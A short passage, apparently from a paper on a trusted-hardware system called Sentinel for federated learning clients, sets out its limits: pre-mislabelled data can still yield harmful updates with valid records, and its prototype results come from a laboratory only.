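Sentinel requires trusted hardware on every client, and it can't replace a test of predictions. It prevents changes to the dataset once training starts, but a client could follow the correct procedure on examples mislabelled beforehand and produce a harmful update with a valid record. The prototype ran the check on small devices with little extra time and memory, but this was in a laboratory, not a deployment.
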